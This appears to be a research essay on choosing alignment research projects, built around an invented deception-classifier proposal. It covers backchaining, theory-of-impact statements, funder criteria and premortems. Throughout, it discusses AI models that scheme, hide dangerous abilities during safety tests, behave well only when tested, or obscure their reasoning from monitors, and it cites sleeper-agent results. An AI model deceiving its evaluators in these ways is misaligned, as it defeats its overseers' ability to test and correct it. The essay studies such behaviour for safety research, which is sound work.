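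Wentworth concludes that anyone who isn't working on the central problem should choose a subproblem and a solution that will be useful no matter how someone else solves the central problem. Otherwise, he writes, the contribution most likely "will not be small; it will be completely worthless."

The story is as critical of naive backchaining as of forward-chaining. The Backward Chainer knew the destination but chose each step by its general direction, without checking which roads could be part of a complete route. One reader of the post argued that the successful friend was also backchaining, because she began by finding the destination on the map. Unlike the Backward Chainer, she looked for something that nearly every complete route would need.

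*The Plan*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, explains why he doesn't trust ordinary trial and error to correct a bad choice of problem. To improve something step by step, engineers must be able to tell when a step has brought them closer to the goal. He accepts that researchers can invent measures of alignment and improve their scores, but he doesn't expect this to bring them much closer to an aligned AI, just as nobody would reach the moon by increasing the range of gliders. He still values engineering as a way to learn. Failed attempts to build amplifiers, for example, led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

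His glider argument fits the deception classifier well, because the team could improve the classifier's score for years without learning whether it was any closer to catching a scheming model. The requirement that work should generalise is less good at exposing this fault. The team could argue that a way to detect lies will be useful whatever form the solution to alignment takes, which is quite plausible if the kind of lie is left unspecified. The team could therefore pass Wentworth's test by describing the detector it would like to have.

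Readers of Wentworth's post raised several objections that would make the test less strict. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that alignment has one central difficulty that will change everything around it. He pointed out that much progress in medicine, computer chess and AI development comes from many small improvements that combine easily. Wentworth answered that somebody has already solved the big problems in such fields, and that the methods of alignment will certainly have to change before superintelligence. Greenblatt thought AI systems might be able to take over the research before that happened. Wentworth replied that people could not safely hand over the work until they had solved the hardest parts, because AI systems might produce research that only looked good. Neither persuaded the other, and who is right depends on what future AI systems will be like.

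Another reader suggested that if someone thinks there is a 65% chance that Alice will choose I-5, it may be reasonable to bet on that and look for petrol stations there. Wentworth agreed, and said that the difficult case is when you have no idea what the main routes could be. This is a considerable concession, because it turns his requirement into one more link in the chain, with a probability of 0.65, which a researcher can weigh like any other.

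The most practical objection is that Wentworth's test would flag even sound projects that aim to gain time. One reader described a "Time Buyer", who works on solutions that may not generalise to the hardest version of the problem but could hold off disaster while others solve it. A lie detector that worked only on this year's models might be such a solution. People in the field disagree about how much time they have, so wrongly flagging these projects could do harm.

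### Perez and quick experiments

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, is more willing to begin with an experiment. In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview, he says he sometimes starts with a problem and looks for an approach that would make progress on it. At other times he notices that a technique seems to be working, pursues it, and works out during the project or afterwards which problem it might help with. He couldn't say which he does more often.

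His case for the second way depends on the experiments being quick. He wanted to know, for example, whether models can tell when somebody is testing them, since a model that can might behave well only during tests. He found the subject hard to discuss in the abstract, so he put some questions to a model and looked at its answers. A trial like this takes a few hours to a day. If the result seems interesting, he writes it up, explains why it might matter, sends it to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. He therefore loses very little time on a poorly chosen problem if he stops there.

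Perez also says when this advice doesn't apply. Junior researchers will probably do worse with a purely bottom-up approach unless they have a mentor who can tell them whether the general direction makes sense. Running many experiments helps less when each one is slow, or when earlier researchers have already found most of the easy results. It also helps little when researchers are unsure what would be worth showing. His example is model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it. Before the "sleeper agents" project, his colleague Evan Hubinger took an approach closer to backchaining and spent about a week thinking about which faults would be worth demonstrating. In that project, Perez's team found that safety training sometimes fails to remove a hidden behaviour.

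A sceptic could object that if an experiment is quick, easy and on a popular subject, somebody else would soon have done it anyway. How much this matters depends on what is holding the field back. If there are already promising lines of research but too few people to pursue them, doing the obvious next experiment quickly and well is valuable. Someone who thinks the existing lines are mostly unpromising should spend more time looking for new ones, and quick experiments within the existing lines would distract from that search.

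Forward-chaining probably produces more mis-specified starts than backchaining, since the researcher may not yet have decided what the work is for. Whether it produces more mis-specified projects depends on what happens after the first good result. The deception team would get one almost immediately, because probes of this kind do very well on requested lies. The team might then naturally write a motivation about scheming models and ask for a year's funding. Perez sends his motivation to colleagues at this point. They would have to check whether the result bears on the stated problem, which a backward chain would have done earlier, because if they only check whether the result is real, they will approve the project.

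### Doing the risky part first

Backchaining takes time too, and a researcher could spend months refining a chain of reasoning when one experiment would have shown that its least certain step was wrong. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) advises starting with the part of a project that will give the most information for the time it takes, measured for instance by how likely it is to fail or how much time an early failure would save. Researchers often start instead with the easiest part, or the one they can finish soonest. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* explains the advice as doing the risky part first, while allowing for how long it takes.

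A case with two tasks shows how the rule works. Suppose both must succeed for the project to succeed, and the team stops if the first one fails. Task A takes time a and succeeds with probability p, and task B takes time b and succeeds independently with probability q. Starting with A takes a + p·b on average, because the team goes on to B only if A succeeds. Starting with B takes b + q·a. Starting with A is therefore quicker when

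(1 − p)/a > (1 − q)/b.

The team should divide each task's chance of failure by the time the task takes, then start with the task with the higher result.

Suppose the deception team needs four months to build its classifier for requested lies and has a 95% chance of succeeding. It could also spend one month testing whether an existing probe of the same kind recognises unrequested lies, with perhaps a 40% chance of a good result. The chance of failure per month is 0.0125 for building the classifier and 0.6 for the test. The team will spend 4.95 months on average if it builds the classifier first and 2.6 months if it runs the test first. In the 60% of cases where the test fails, running it first means losing one month instead of five.

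Many people would still build the classifier first. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Steinhardt's essay, a commenter observed that even smart people tend to avoid the part of a project that would show them they were doing the wrong thing, often without realising it. A team that follows a fixed rule for ordering tasks will find that part harder to avoid.

The evidence for the rule is thin. Steinhardt reports that he had made little progress for over a year before he adopted his approach and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed. This is one person's experience of finishing projects, and a project aimed at the wrong problem can still be finished on time.

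The rule also applies only to tasks that somebody has put on the list. The original deception proposal doesn't include a test on unrequested lies, so the team could follow Steinhardt's advice and still use its first month to check whether it could afford the computing. A backward chain can supply the missing task, because the team has to name the step from requested lies to a model's own lies. The two methods therefore work better together, and the chain needn't be long or polished before the team tests its weakest link. Perez's quick experiments would suit that test well, though the team would choose the experiment because a bad result would end the project, rather than because a good result seemed likely.

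### Leaving the theory of victory to other people

Most researchers will never work out a full theory of victory, and perhaps they don't need to. A few people could take responsibility for the whole problem, keeping track of what still needs doing and fitting together the work of everyone else, who would each pick one part they can do well. This arrangement suits differences in ability and commitment, and it doesn't need a central planner.

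It is advice about how to organise a community more than a plan for making AI safe, so nobody can check it for a weak link the way they could check a moratorium. It also works badly if people disagree about what the problem is. If one person mainly fears that AI systems will escape human control and another mainly fears that a few people will use AI to seize power, they could easily produce parts that work against each other. For instance, one might press for more secrecy about the same research that the other wants to make more open.

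Mis-specified projects are especially harmful under this arrangement. If the deception team announces a detector that is 95% accurate, the people overseeing the whole problem may decide that deception has been dealt with and send the next researcher elsewhere. That does much more harm than wasting one team's year. Asking researchers to report the limits of their work would help a little, but a team that has confused requested lies with strategic deception doesn't know its work's most important limit. Somebody outside the team would have to test the detector on lies that nobody requested before anyone treated deception as solved.

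## Theory-of-impact statements: what they contain and who asks for them

A theory of impact only has to explain how one project would reduce one risk. Funders ask applicants for this more often than for an explanation of how the whole alignment problem gets solved, which they rarely expect.

### The links in a theory of impact

A complete theory of impact has six links:

1. The threat model, which describes how the harm would come about. For the deception classifier, a model hides a dangerous ability during a safety test, so its developers release it.
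2. The part of the threat that the project addresses. The classifier wouldn't stop a model from deceiving anyone, but it could make the deception visible before the release.
3. The output, which is whatever the team will hand over, such as a trained classifier and the code to run it.
4. The reason to expect the output to work on the systems that matter. Here those are more capable future models that deceive for their own ends, so the team can't experiment on them yet.
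5. The adopter, meaning the people who would use the output, and what they would do differently as a result.
6. The counterfactual, or what would have happened without the project. If another group would have released an equally good classifier a month later, the project gains only a month.

People tend to skip the second link because the first seems to cover it. For example, iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal for training an AI system under the supervision of a person assisted by earlier versions of it. The proposal mainly concerns whether developers are training the system towards the right goal. Saying only that it addresses "misaligned AI" would be misleading, because the system could still learn some other goal that happened to produce good behaviour during training.

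Suppose the team delivers exactly the output it promised. The expected reduction in risk is then roughly

R × a × w × u × (1 − c).

R is the probability of the harm, and a is the share of cases in which the part the project addresses makes the difference. w is the probability that the output works on the systems that matter, and u is the probability that the right people use it and act on it. c is the probability that somebody else would have supplied the same thing in time. Each figure has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. If R is 2%, a is 50%, w is 20%, u is 50% and c is 60%, the project reduces the risk by 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,500. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain.

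R is the same for every project that cites the same threat, so an eloquent account of the danger doesn't help a reader tell a good project from a bad one. If a, w or u is close to zero, the project is mis-specified. If c is high, the fault is different, because the problem gets solved but would have been solved without the grant.

### Two statements for the deception classifier

The team might write this statement, which is invented, like the proposal:

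> Advanced AI systems may learn to deceive their developers. A system that behaved well in safety tests and then pursued its own goals after release could cause a catastrophe. We will train a classifier that detects deception from a model's internal activations with 95% accuracy. AI companies could run it on new models and hold back any that are deceptive, which would directly reduce this risk.

The statement contains a threat, an output and an adopter, in a sensible order, but the fourth link is missing. The gap is hard to notice because "deception" means requested lies in the third sentence and deception by models with aims of their own in the fourth. The team also writes that companies "could" run the classifier, without giving any reason to think they would, and leaves out the counterfactual.

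A stronger statement might read:

> A model might hide a dangerous ability during a safety test so that its developers release it. We want to detect this before release. We will train a classifier on lies that we told a model to tell, because we can label these reliably. We don't know whether it will recognise lies that nobody requested. Earlier classifiers have sometimes done so and sometimes done worse than guessing. We will test ours on unrequested lies in the second month, and stop if it catches fewer than half of them. Even if it does well, it might not work on more capable models. The head of testing at one AI company has agreed to run the classifier alongside the existing tests, and to delay a release for a week if it raises an alarm. Other groups are training classifiers on requested lies, but they have no shared set of unrequested lies to test them on. We will publish our set whatever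 the result.

The fourth link is still uncertain in this version, but the team has stated it and included a test for it. Unfortunately, this version is also less impressive. A reviewer who reads "95% accuracy" in one application and "we don't know" in another may well prefer the first, so applicants have a reason to leave out the uncertain link unless the funder asks for it.

Theories of impact are also prone to this fault because teams start from an output they already want to produce, and they can find a route from almost any output to some benefit.

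### What funders ask for

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, long enough for either of the invented statements. The funder aimed to reply within two weeks. It told some applicants to revise and resubmit their idea, which gave them a chance to fix a badly aimed project.

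Open Philanthropy supplied two threat models itself. In one, companies and governments give important work to AI agents of roughly human ability, and the agents turn out to have goals that nobody gave them. In the other, AI systems become far more capable than people, and safety techniques that worked on earlier systems fail. Open Philanthropy told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to these concerns.

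Open Philanthropy (2025) also published criteria for each area, and the area closest to the deception classifier was "activation monitoring". It said that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet shown such classifiers to be useful for realistic oversight. Its main condition was that applicants compare their classifier with strong alternatives, such as a language model trained or prompted to do the same job. It preferred, but didn't require, classifiers that still worked when the data changed. The original deception team could therefore have met the main condition by adding such a comparison, without testing its classifier on lies the model hadn't been told to tell.

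Open Philanthropy was stricter about unlearning, making a model forget dangerous knowledge. An unlearning method had to withstand an attacker with full access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Open Philanthropy suggested testing this by giving the attacker some of the removed facts and checking whether they could recover others. A method that only stopped the model from talking about virology would fail, so this requirement makes the fourth link part of the test.

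A similar condition for lie detectors would have required testing them on lies the model was not told to tell. The funder knew the distinction, since in its research area on undesirable behaviour it preferred cases where a model misbehaves by accident to cases where someone instructs it to do harm. It may have left out such a condition to allow early work on lie detection, because researchers have so few confirmed examples of strategic deception.

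Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists theory of change first among six criteria. Reviewers consider whether the project has a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justifies the proposed activities. The second question is better for finding mis-specified projects. The deception team's strategy of detecting deception before release is plausible, but it doesn't justify spending a year on lies the model was asked to tell.

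For research projects, Coefficient Giving suggests another useful test, which is to ask whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A developer worried about a scheming model would have little reason to act differently if the deception classifier scored 95% on requested lies than if it scored 75%, so the experiment isn't measuring what the developer needs to know.

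Coefficient judges first-stage applications mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. It therefore looks at a project's purpose early, when the applicant has spent perhaps an hour on the form. But it usually gives no feedback at that stage, so an applicant whose theory has a faulty step may never find out which step it was.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is more relaxed. In *Our grantmaking process*, it says it is most excited by a clear theory of change but will still support a vaguer or less direct case if its managers think the project is good enough. This policy is easy to defend because a clear statement can still be weak, like the one above, and a researcher who admits having only a rough idea of who would use a result helps a reviewer more than one who invents a user.

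The fund's scoring may be a bigger problem. One manager assesses the application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Suppose three managers give the deception proposal 4, 4 and 5, while a fourth notices the substitution and gives it 0. The average is 3.25, so the fund approves the grant. One broken link makes the other links worthless, but averaging can let the managers who missed it outvote the one who spotted it. Averaging is more reasonable for combining opinions about how good a proposal is.

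### What researchers ask of one another

Researchers can put similar questions to their own papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire to help researchers analyse how their work affects existential risk from AI. Near the start, researchers explain how they intend the work to reduce this risk and which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes it directly affects. They also describe a future scenario in which the research direction could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least be highly beneficial.

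The deception team could easily describe such a scenario, because reliable lie detection might well prevent a disaster. But the scenario supports the research direction, and this classifier may contribute nothing to it. Asking how the work is "intended" to reduce risk has the same weakness, since the team's intentions are good. The question about direct effects is harder to evade. An accurate answer would be that the classifier affects models that lie when told to, which isn't much of a hazard.

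Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers as examples. MATS later put their paper on the reading list for its research plans and linked to it from the marking scheme. But MATS gave participants its own headings, so this is only weak evidence that researchers use the sheet itself.

AI Safety Camp, which assembles small teams for safety projects, includes a more direct question in its proposal template. It suggests that project leaders list the assumptions about AI and human society on which their theory of change depends. To answer, the deception team would have to write something like "a model that lies for its own reasons looks the same inside as one that lies on request", and a reader could immediately ask for evidence. However, the question is only a suggestion for people unsure what to write. The template's risks section covers only harm the project might do, so it misses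 mis-specified projects for the same reason as ARPA-H's question about risks.

Outsiders sometimes write the theory of impact instead. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research described the field one research agenda at a time, spending about two hours on each entry. A typical entry has a theory of change, a "target case" (average, pessimistic or worst-case) and a list of the standard alignment problems the work bears on. The reviewers admit they specialize in almost none of it. But they aren't applying for a grant to do the work, so they have less reason to exaggerate its benefits.

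The entries differ in how well they expose the fourth link. One agenda is to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming. Arb Research notes that this works only if the writing reflects how the model really reasons and training doesn't teach the model to obscure it. Researchers can look for evidence on both conditions. The entry on detecting deception from activations states no such condition. According to its theory of change, mapping activations to concepts that people understand would reveal deceptive alignment even in a model whose behaviour looked perfectly safe. The entry connects this work to three standard problems but leaves out a superintelligence fooling its human supervisors, which seems the closest match and appears in several other entries. Two hours is probably too little time to test a theory of change.

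### Marks for MATS research plans

MATS set the fullest of these exercises for its summer 2024 cohort. Participants wrote a plan of about two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours. The marking scheme in MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) gave 20 points to the threat model, 40 to the theory of change, and 40 to the planned activities and outputs. Markers considered whether the project's proposed way of reducing risk seemed reasonable and whether the participant had identified the key assumptions. They also considered neglectedness, which is close to asking whether the work would happen without the project. The scheme has no criterion for who would adopt the result.

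Adding up the marks has the same problem as averaging scores. The 40 points for the theory of change cover the mechanism of impact, an analysis of risks and the transparency of the reasoning. If markers split those points equally among the three, a plan that got none for its mechanism could still score about 87 out of 100. MATS reported that the median plan in its winter 2023–24 cohort, marked by former participants, scored 76.

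MATS also wanted the plan to serve two purposes that partly conflict. It wanted participants to evaluate their projects critically, and also to learn to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully", so it modelled the plan on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports alignment researchers. A critical evaluation should include any step in the theory of impact that doesn't hold, but a participant who finds one while writing may be tempted to leave it out to be more persuasive.

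This temptation is stronger because, according to MATS, fellows have traditionally submitted the plan midway through the programme, after putting weeks into the project. In one stream described in MATS's *Founding & Field-Building*, the mentor and fellow "pressure-test" the project's theory of change together and aim to settle on a concrete project within two weeks. This seems more likely to change a project than a plan submitted midway.

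In the winter cohort, MATS used plan grades, mentors' endorsements and outside funding to decide who could stay for an extension, and accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied. The plan therefore had a practical purpose, although mentors' opinions may have mattered much more. Participants thought they had become better at constructing theories of change, by an average of 1.25 points out of 10, but they reported larger gains in technical depth, breadth of knowledge and research taste. One mentor was grateful that a MATS research manager had helped a participant write reports, because the manager knew the expected structure. This help saved time, but it also suggests that part of the skill was knowing what the form required.

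*D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's records from 2026, compares plan scores with two later outcomes in three successive cohorts. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means that both measures put people in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Cohort | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Correlation with having published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
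| 7 | +0.23 (72 people) | +0.08 (76 people) |
| 8 | +0.11 (98 people) | −0.03 (100 people) |
| 9 | +0.06 (86 people) | +0.04 (87 people) |

All of these are weak. Even if there were no relationship, a group of 72 people would show a correlation of 0.23 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

Neither outcome measures whether a project addressed the right problem, so the low correlations don't show that the marks are noise. The deception team could impress its mentor and publish a good paper about requested lies. Mentors' ratings are also coarse. *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026) found that their separate ratings mostly rise and fall together, as though each mentor had a single overall impression. Correlations this low might therefore come from markers who were excellent at spotting mis-specified projects or from markers who guessed. To find out which,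 somebody would have to check whether the finished projects' results bore on the threats named in their plans.

### When the funder writes the threat model

When the funder writes the threat model, as Open Philanthropy did, applicants don't need to use half of a 300-word form to describe the dangers of AI, and they can't gain much by describing them well. Reviewers can focus on the later links, where the deception team goes wrong. The funder may also know more about the risks than an applicant who is new to the field.

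But applicants then only have to match the funder's threat model, so nobody in the process has much reason to question it. Suppose a funder supports 40 projects, and its threat model has a 10% chance of being wrong, while each applicant's own would have a 30% chance. On average, 4 projects will address the wrong threat if the funder writes the model and 12 if the applicants do. But with the funder's model there is a 10% chance that all 40 are wrong together, which would almost never happen if applicants made their mistakes independently. If the funder's model is wrong, a reviewer who checks proposals against it would pass all 40.

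Using more than one threat model helps if one can be wrong while another is right. If two threat models each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. Open Philanthropy's two threat models probably aren't that independent, since both depend on AI systems acquiring goals their developers didn't intend.

Open Philanthropy warned that its 21 research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and that its priorities would probably change. It was willing to fund some work outside them. One of the areas was conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI, which is where someone might find a mistake in a threat model. But the funder set a high bar for this area and two others, and encouraged applicants considering several areas to choose a different one. This may have been sensible for each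 grant, because conceptual work is hard to judge from a short application, but across the programme it made the funder less likely to find out if its threat models were wrong.

A mistake could also spread beyond the call. MATS recommends Open Philanthropy's list of areas, along with several other people's lists, as a source of ideas for people founding new projects. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS counted a grant from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund as an external evaluation of a participant's research. A researcher could therefore take a project's threat model from a funder's list, win that funder's money, and then cite the grant as independent evidence of the project's quality.

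Selection can also favour people who already agree about which risks matter. Applicants for the summer 2026 MATS cohort ranked AI risks and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another unsigned analysis of the same records, calls this a theory-of-change score. Among about 2,200 applicants, 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth were on at least one research stream's list of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth. This doesn't show that agreement got anybody in, because people who know the field well might both match the ordering and be better candidates. But the score measures agreement, so someone with a good reason for an unusual ranking would do badly on it. The analysis recommends keeping the question as a low-effort and effective screen, but it shows only that the score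 helps to predict whom the streams prefer.

Some funders are choosing more of the problems themselves, which moves them closer to the role of a DARPA programme manager. After its governance call closed, Coefficient Giving announced that more of its staff would look for and try to fill important gaps in the field, leaving less time for open calls of that kind. The *AI Safety Fund*, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, will spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks".

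A funder could limit the damage from its own mistakes by reserving some of its money for applicants who argue for a different threat model. In the example above, if it gives 30 grants to projects that match its own model and 10 to projects with independent models, the average number of badly aimed projects rises from 4 to 6. But if the funder's model is wrong, about 7 of the 40 projects will still be aimed at a real threat, instead of none.

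## Premortems: the procedure and the experiments

People who write a theory of impact are arguing that their project will help, so they have little reason to look hard for a link that doesn't hold. A premortem gives them one, because the team has to explain why the project failed. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the exercise, which he devised, roughly as follows:

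1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally leave out as impolitic.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then everyone else reads out a different one, and they continue until they have recorded them all.
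5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

The Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis* allows about an hour for the version in Klein's book *The Power of Intuition* and warns that it needs a strong facilitator. Process Excellence Network, a website for managers, adds a final step that isn't in Klein's article, in which the team periodically reviews the reasons for failure it listed.

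### Why assuming failure might help

Klein gives two reasons to expect more from a premortem than from asking people what could go wrong. One is that a premortem treats the failure as certain. Someone asked what might go wrong can reasonably answer that the plan looks fine, but someone told that it has already failed has to explain why. Klein calls this prospective hindsight, because people look back on something that hasn't happened yet.

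A premortem also gives people permission to criticise a plan, which may seem disloyal in an ordinary meeting. The wish to fit in can keep people quiet in an ordinary meeting but prompt them to speak in a premortem. McDermott (2023) describes both situations. At a class Klein taught in 2022, he gave the participants time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but kept quiet. About twenty years earlier, when Klein asked a meeting why an imaginary future project had failed, she had felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room.

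Klein's best example is a project to give military air-campaign planners the latest algorithms. One team member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so it would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

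This comes close to catching a mis-specified project, since the team could have delivered the algorithms it promised without helping the planners. But a premortem can only get people to say what they already know, so this one depended on somebody in the room knowing about the laptops.

### The 30% figure

Klein's article cites a single study, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), which he says found that prospective hindsight increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Jason Collins describes the result differently in *The premortem*. He says that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

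Suppose a team gives ten reasons for a failure, and four are right. If a premortem adds three wrong reasons, the team has 30% more reasons but still only four correct ones, and the share that is correct falls from 40% to 31%.

The claim, which was originally about the number of explanations, changed again when other people repeated it. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), written by contractors who run facilities for the US Department of Energy, cites Klein's article for an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

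Extra reasons can still help if each has some chance of being the one that matters. Suppose each reason has an independent 1% chance of being "the project addresses the wrong problem". The chance that at least one of n reasons says this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten reasons and 12% for thirteen. If a different question raised the chance per reason to 10%, ten reasons would give a 65% chance. A team that wants to catch this fault should therefore pay more attention to what it asks people to explain than to how many reasons they list.

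### Experiments on confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Collins reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem condition.

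Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan deserves less confidence. The experiment used a single plan, so it couldn't show whether students became better at telling bad plans from good ones. The rise in confidence afterwards is also a little worrying, because the deception team could list ten ways to miss its 95% target, find a solution to each, and end up more confident in a project that is still aimed at the wrong problem.

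Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes a version of the premortem in which one group explains a disaster and another explains a great success. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested these framings separately in *Premortem*, a 2020 poster. They showed 53 students a plan that gave everyone at a university five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the others, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty. Imagining success had no clear effect compared with the unrelated task.

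In a further experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between those who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group, but the sample was too small to show that the two are equally good. They also conclude that the change in procedure led to better ideas, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding, and leave the effect on reasons and solutions to later studies.

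The largest and most discouraging test of premortems is *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), which covers three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some then imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it, while others imagined a good outcome, an unspecified one, or nothing. The premortem reduced overconfidence, particularly compared with imagining a good outcome. But people who imagined failing tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or changing a prediction.

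This suggests that premortems may miss mis-specified projects, because the choice of problem is entirely within the team's control. A researcher with the same tendency would write that computing prices rose or that a rival published first, not that the team had collected the wrong kind of lies.

The result may not carry over to research teams. Luck decides many basketball games, so blaming it may be accurate. The participants were also explaining their own failures, whereas in a team, someone else can point out a mistake that the project leader would rather blame on luck. I still expect the problem to be serious when one applicant fills in a form alone.

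### Experiments on the quality of plans

*How to Catch a Black Swan*, by Gallop, was a better test of the reasons themselves. It compared premortems with brainstorming as ways to find risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo. According to Collins, the participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly divided into teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the techniques, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the plan and recommend changes to it. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off a torpedo near its target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

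A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and the changes for creativity and usefulness. The premortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 on both scales and suggested more effective changes. The scenario came from a real case, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the potentially catastrophic problems that people had missed at the time.

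Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting Klein's claim about correct reasons, because some of the answers were known from history. But it was small, since 101 people make 17 to 25 teams of that size, or only about ten per technique.

An experiment with Army cadets went further by having people carry out their plans. Fifty-two cadets, working in teams, completed six timed field exercises, using a premortem for three and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other three. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate, and they took no longer to plan or finish. *Premortem light*, which describes what appears to be the same test, adds that the plans themselves were better. Each team used both methods, so the difference couldn't have come from better teams being assigned to one of them.

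Two laboratory experiments in the same series compared the premortem with imagining a worst-case scenario. In one, 72 people from university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different types of reason. This matters for mis-specified projects because it suggests that changing the prompt can change which faults people think of, even when they give the same number of reasons.

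EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems of real projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The premortems identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each, and took about three hours apiece. Projects later entered 425 risks in their official registers. Premortems had identified 313 of these (74%), and a more detailed review of each project's activities found the rest.

The 74% is less impressive than it seems because the premortem came first. Whichever method a team uses first will find most of the obvious risks, and the next can add only those the first one missed. To find out how much the premortem contributed, EFCOG would have needed some projects where the detailed review came first.

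### What the experiments leave out

The experiments didn't report whether anyone noticed that a plan had the wrong objective. The researchers mostly measured confidence, the number and type of reasons, changes to the plan, or how well people carried it out. In most cases they also supplied the objective. The engineers had to find risks in adding a fuse to a torpedo but didn't have to decide whether it needed one. The cadets had to get through the exercises, and the experimenters would have seen anyone who objected that the exercise was pointless as avoiding the task.

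Participants in Gandhi and colleagues' health study set their own goals, so some may have chosen badly. For example, someone who wanted to sleep better might have set a goal of walking more. But the researchers classified reasons for failure by whether they were within the person's control, which wouldn't distinguish "I didn't walk enough" from "walking wasn't what I needed".

The Savannah River script shows how a leader's description of failure can exclude solving the wrong problem. EFCOG's facilitator tells the team that the project was "way over budget, way past due date", and that it led to lawsuits and job losses. This description wouldn't fit a project that finished on time and under budget but solved the wrong problem.

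Other parts of EFCOG's procedure are more promising. The briefing covers the first period of operation as well as construction, so participants have to think about whether what gets built will be useful. EFCOG also suggests inviting "wild card" members, experienced people who have no direct connection to the project and usually challenge the status quo. For the deception classifier, a good choice would be someone who runs safety tests at an AI company and would have to decide whether to believe its warnings.

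### Two premortems for the deception classifier

Suppose the team behind the invented proposal runs an ordinary premortem, then a second one in which the leader announces that the classifier worked but nothing became safer. The table shows what might happen, using reasons that are also invented.

| | "The classifier failed" | "It worked and nothing became safer" |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader announces | A year has passed, and our classifier has failed spectacularly. | A year has passed, and our classifier sorts 97% of new statements correctly. No AI system is any safer. |
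| Reasons people write down | We reached only 88%. The model was too large for our computers. Some labels were wrong. Our best engineer left. | It learned to recognise our instruction to lie, and a scheming model gets no such instruction. No developer ran it. A developer ran it and released the model anyway. Another group already had one just as good. |
| What the team changes | It chooses a smaller model, has two people check each label and trains a second engineer. | It tests the classifier on lies that nobody requested before doing anything else, and looks for a developer willing to use it. |

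The reasons in the middle column are sensible, and a team that addressed them would be more likely to reach 95%. But people will probably take failure to mean missing the team's own target, as with the Heilmeier question about risks, although someone could still write that the classifier missed a scheming model.

When the leader announces that the classifier reached 97%, participants can't blame the failure on the computers or the engineer who left. They have to explain why the result didn't reduce risk, and the step from result to reduced risk is where this proposal goes wrong.

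The chance that the project fails to make anything safer is

P(misses target) + P(hits target) × P(no benefit, given that it hits target),

assuming that missing the target brings no benefit. Suppose the team has a 30% chance of missing it, and an 80% chance of achieving nothing useful even if it hits it. The total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86. The ordinary premortem is mostly about the 0.30. The remaining 0.56, nearly two-thirds of the total, comes from cases where the team does exactly what it promised.

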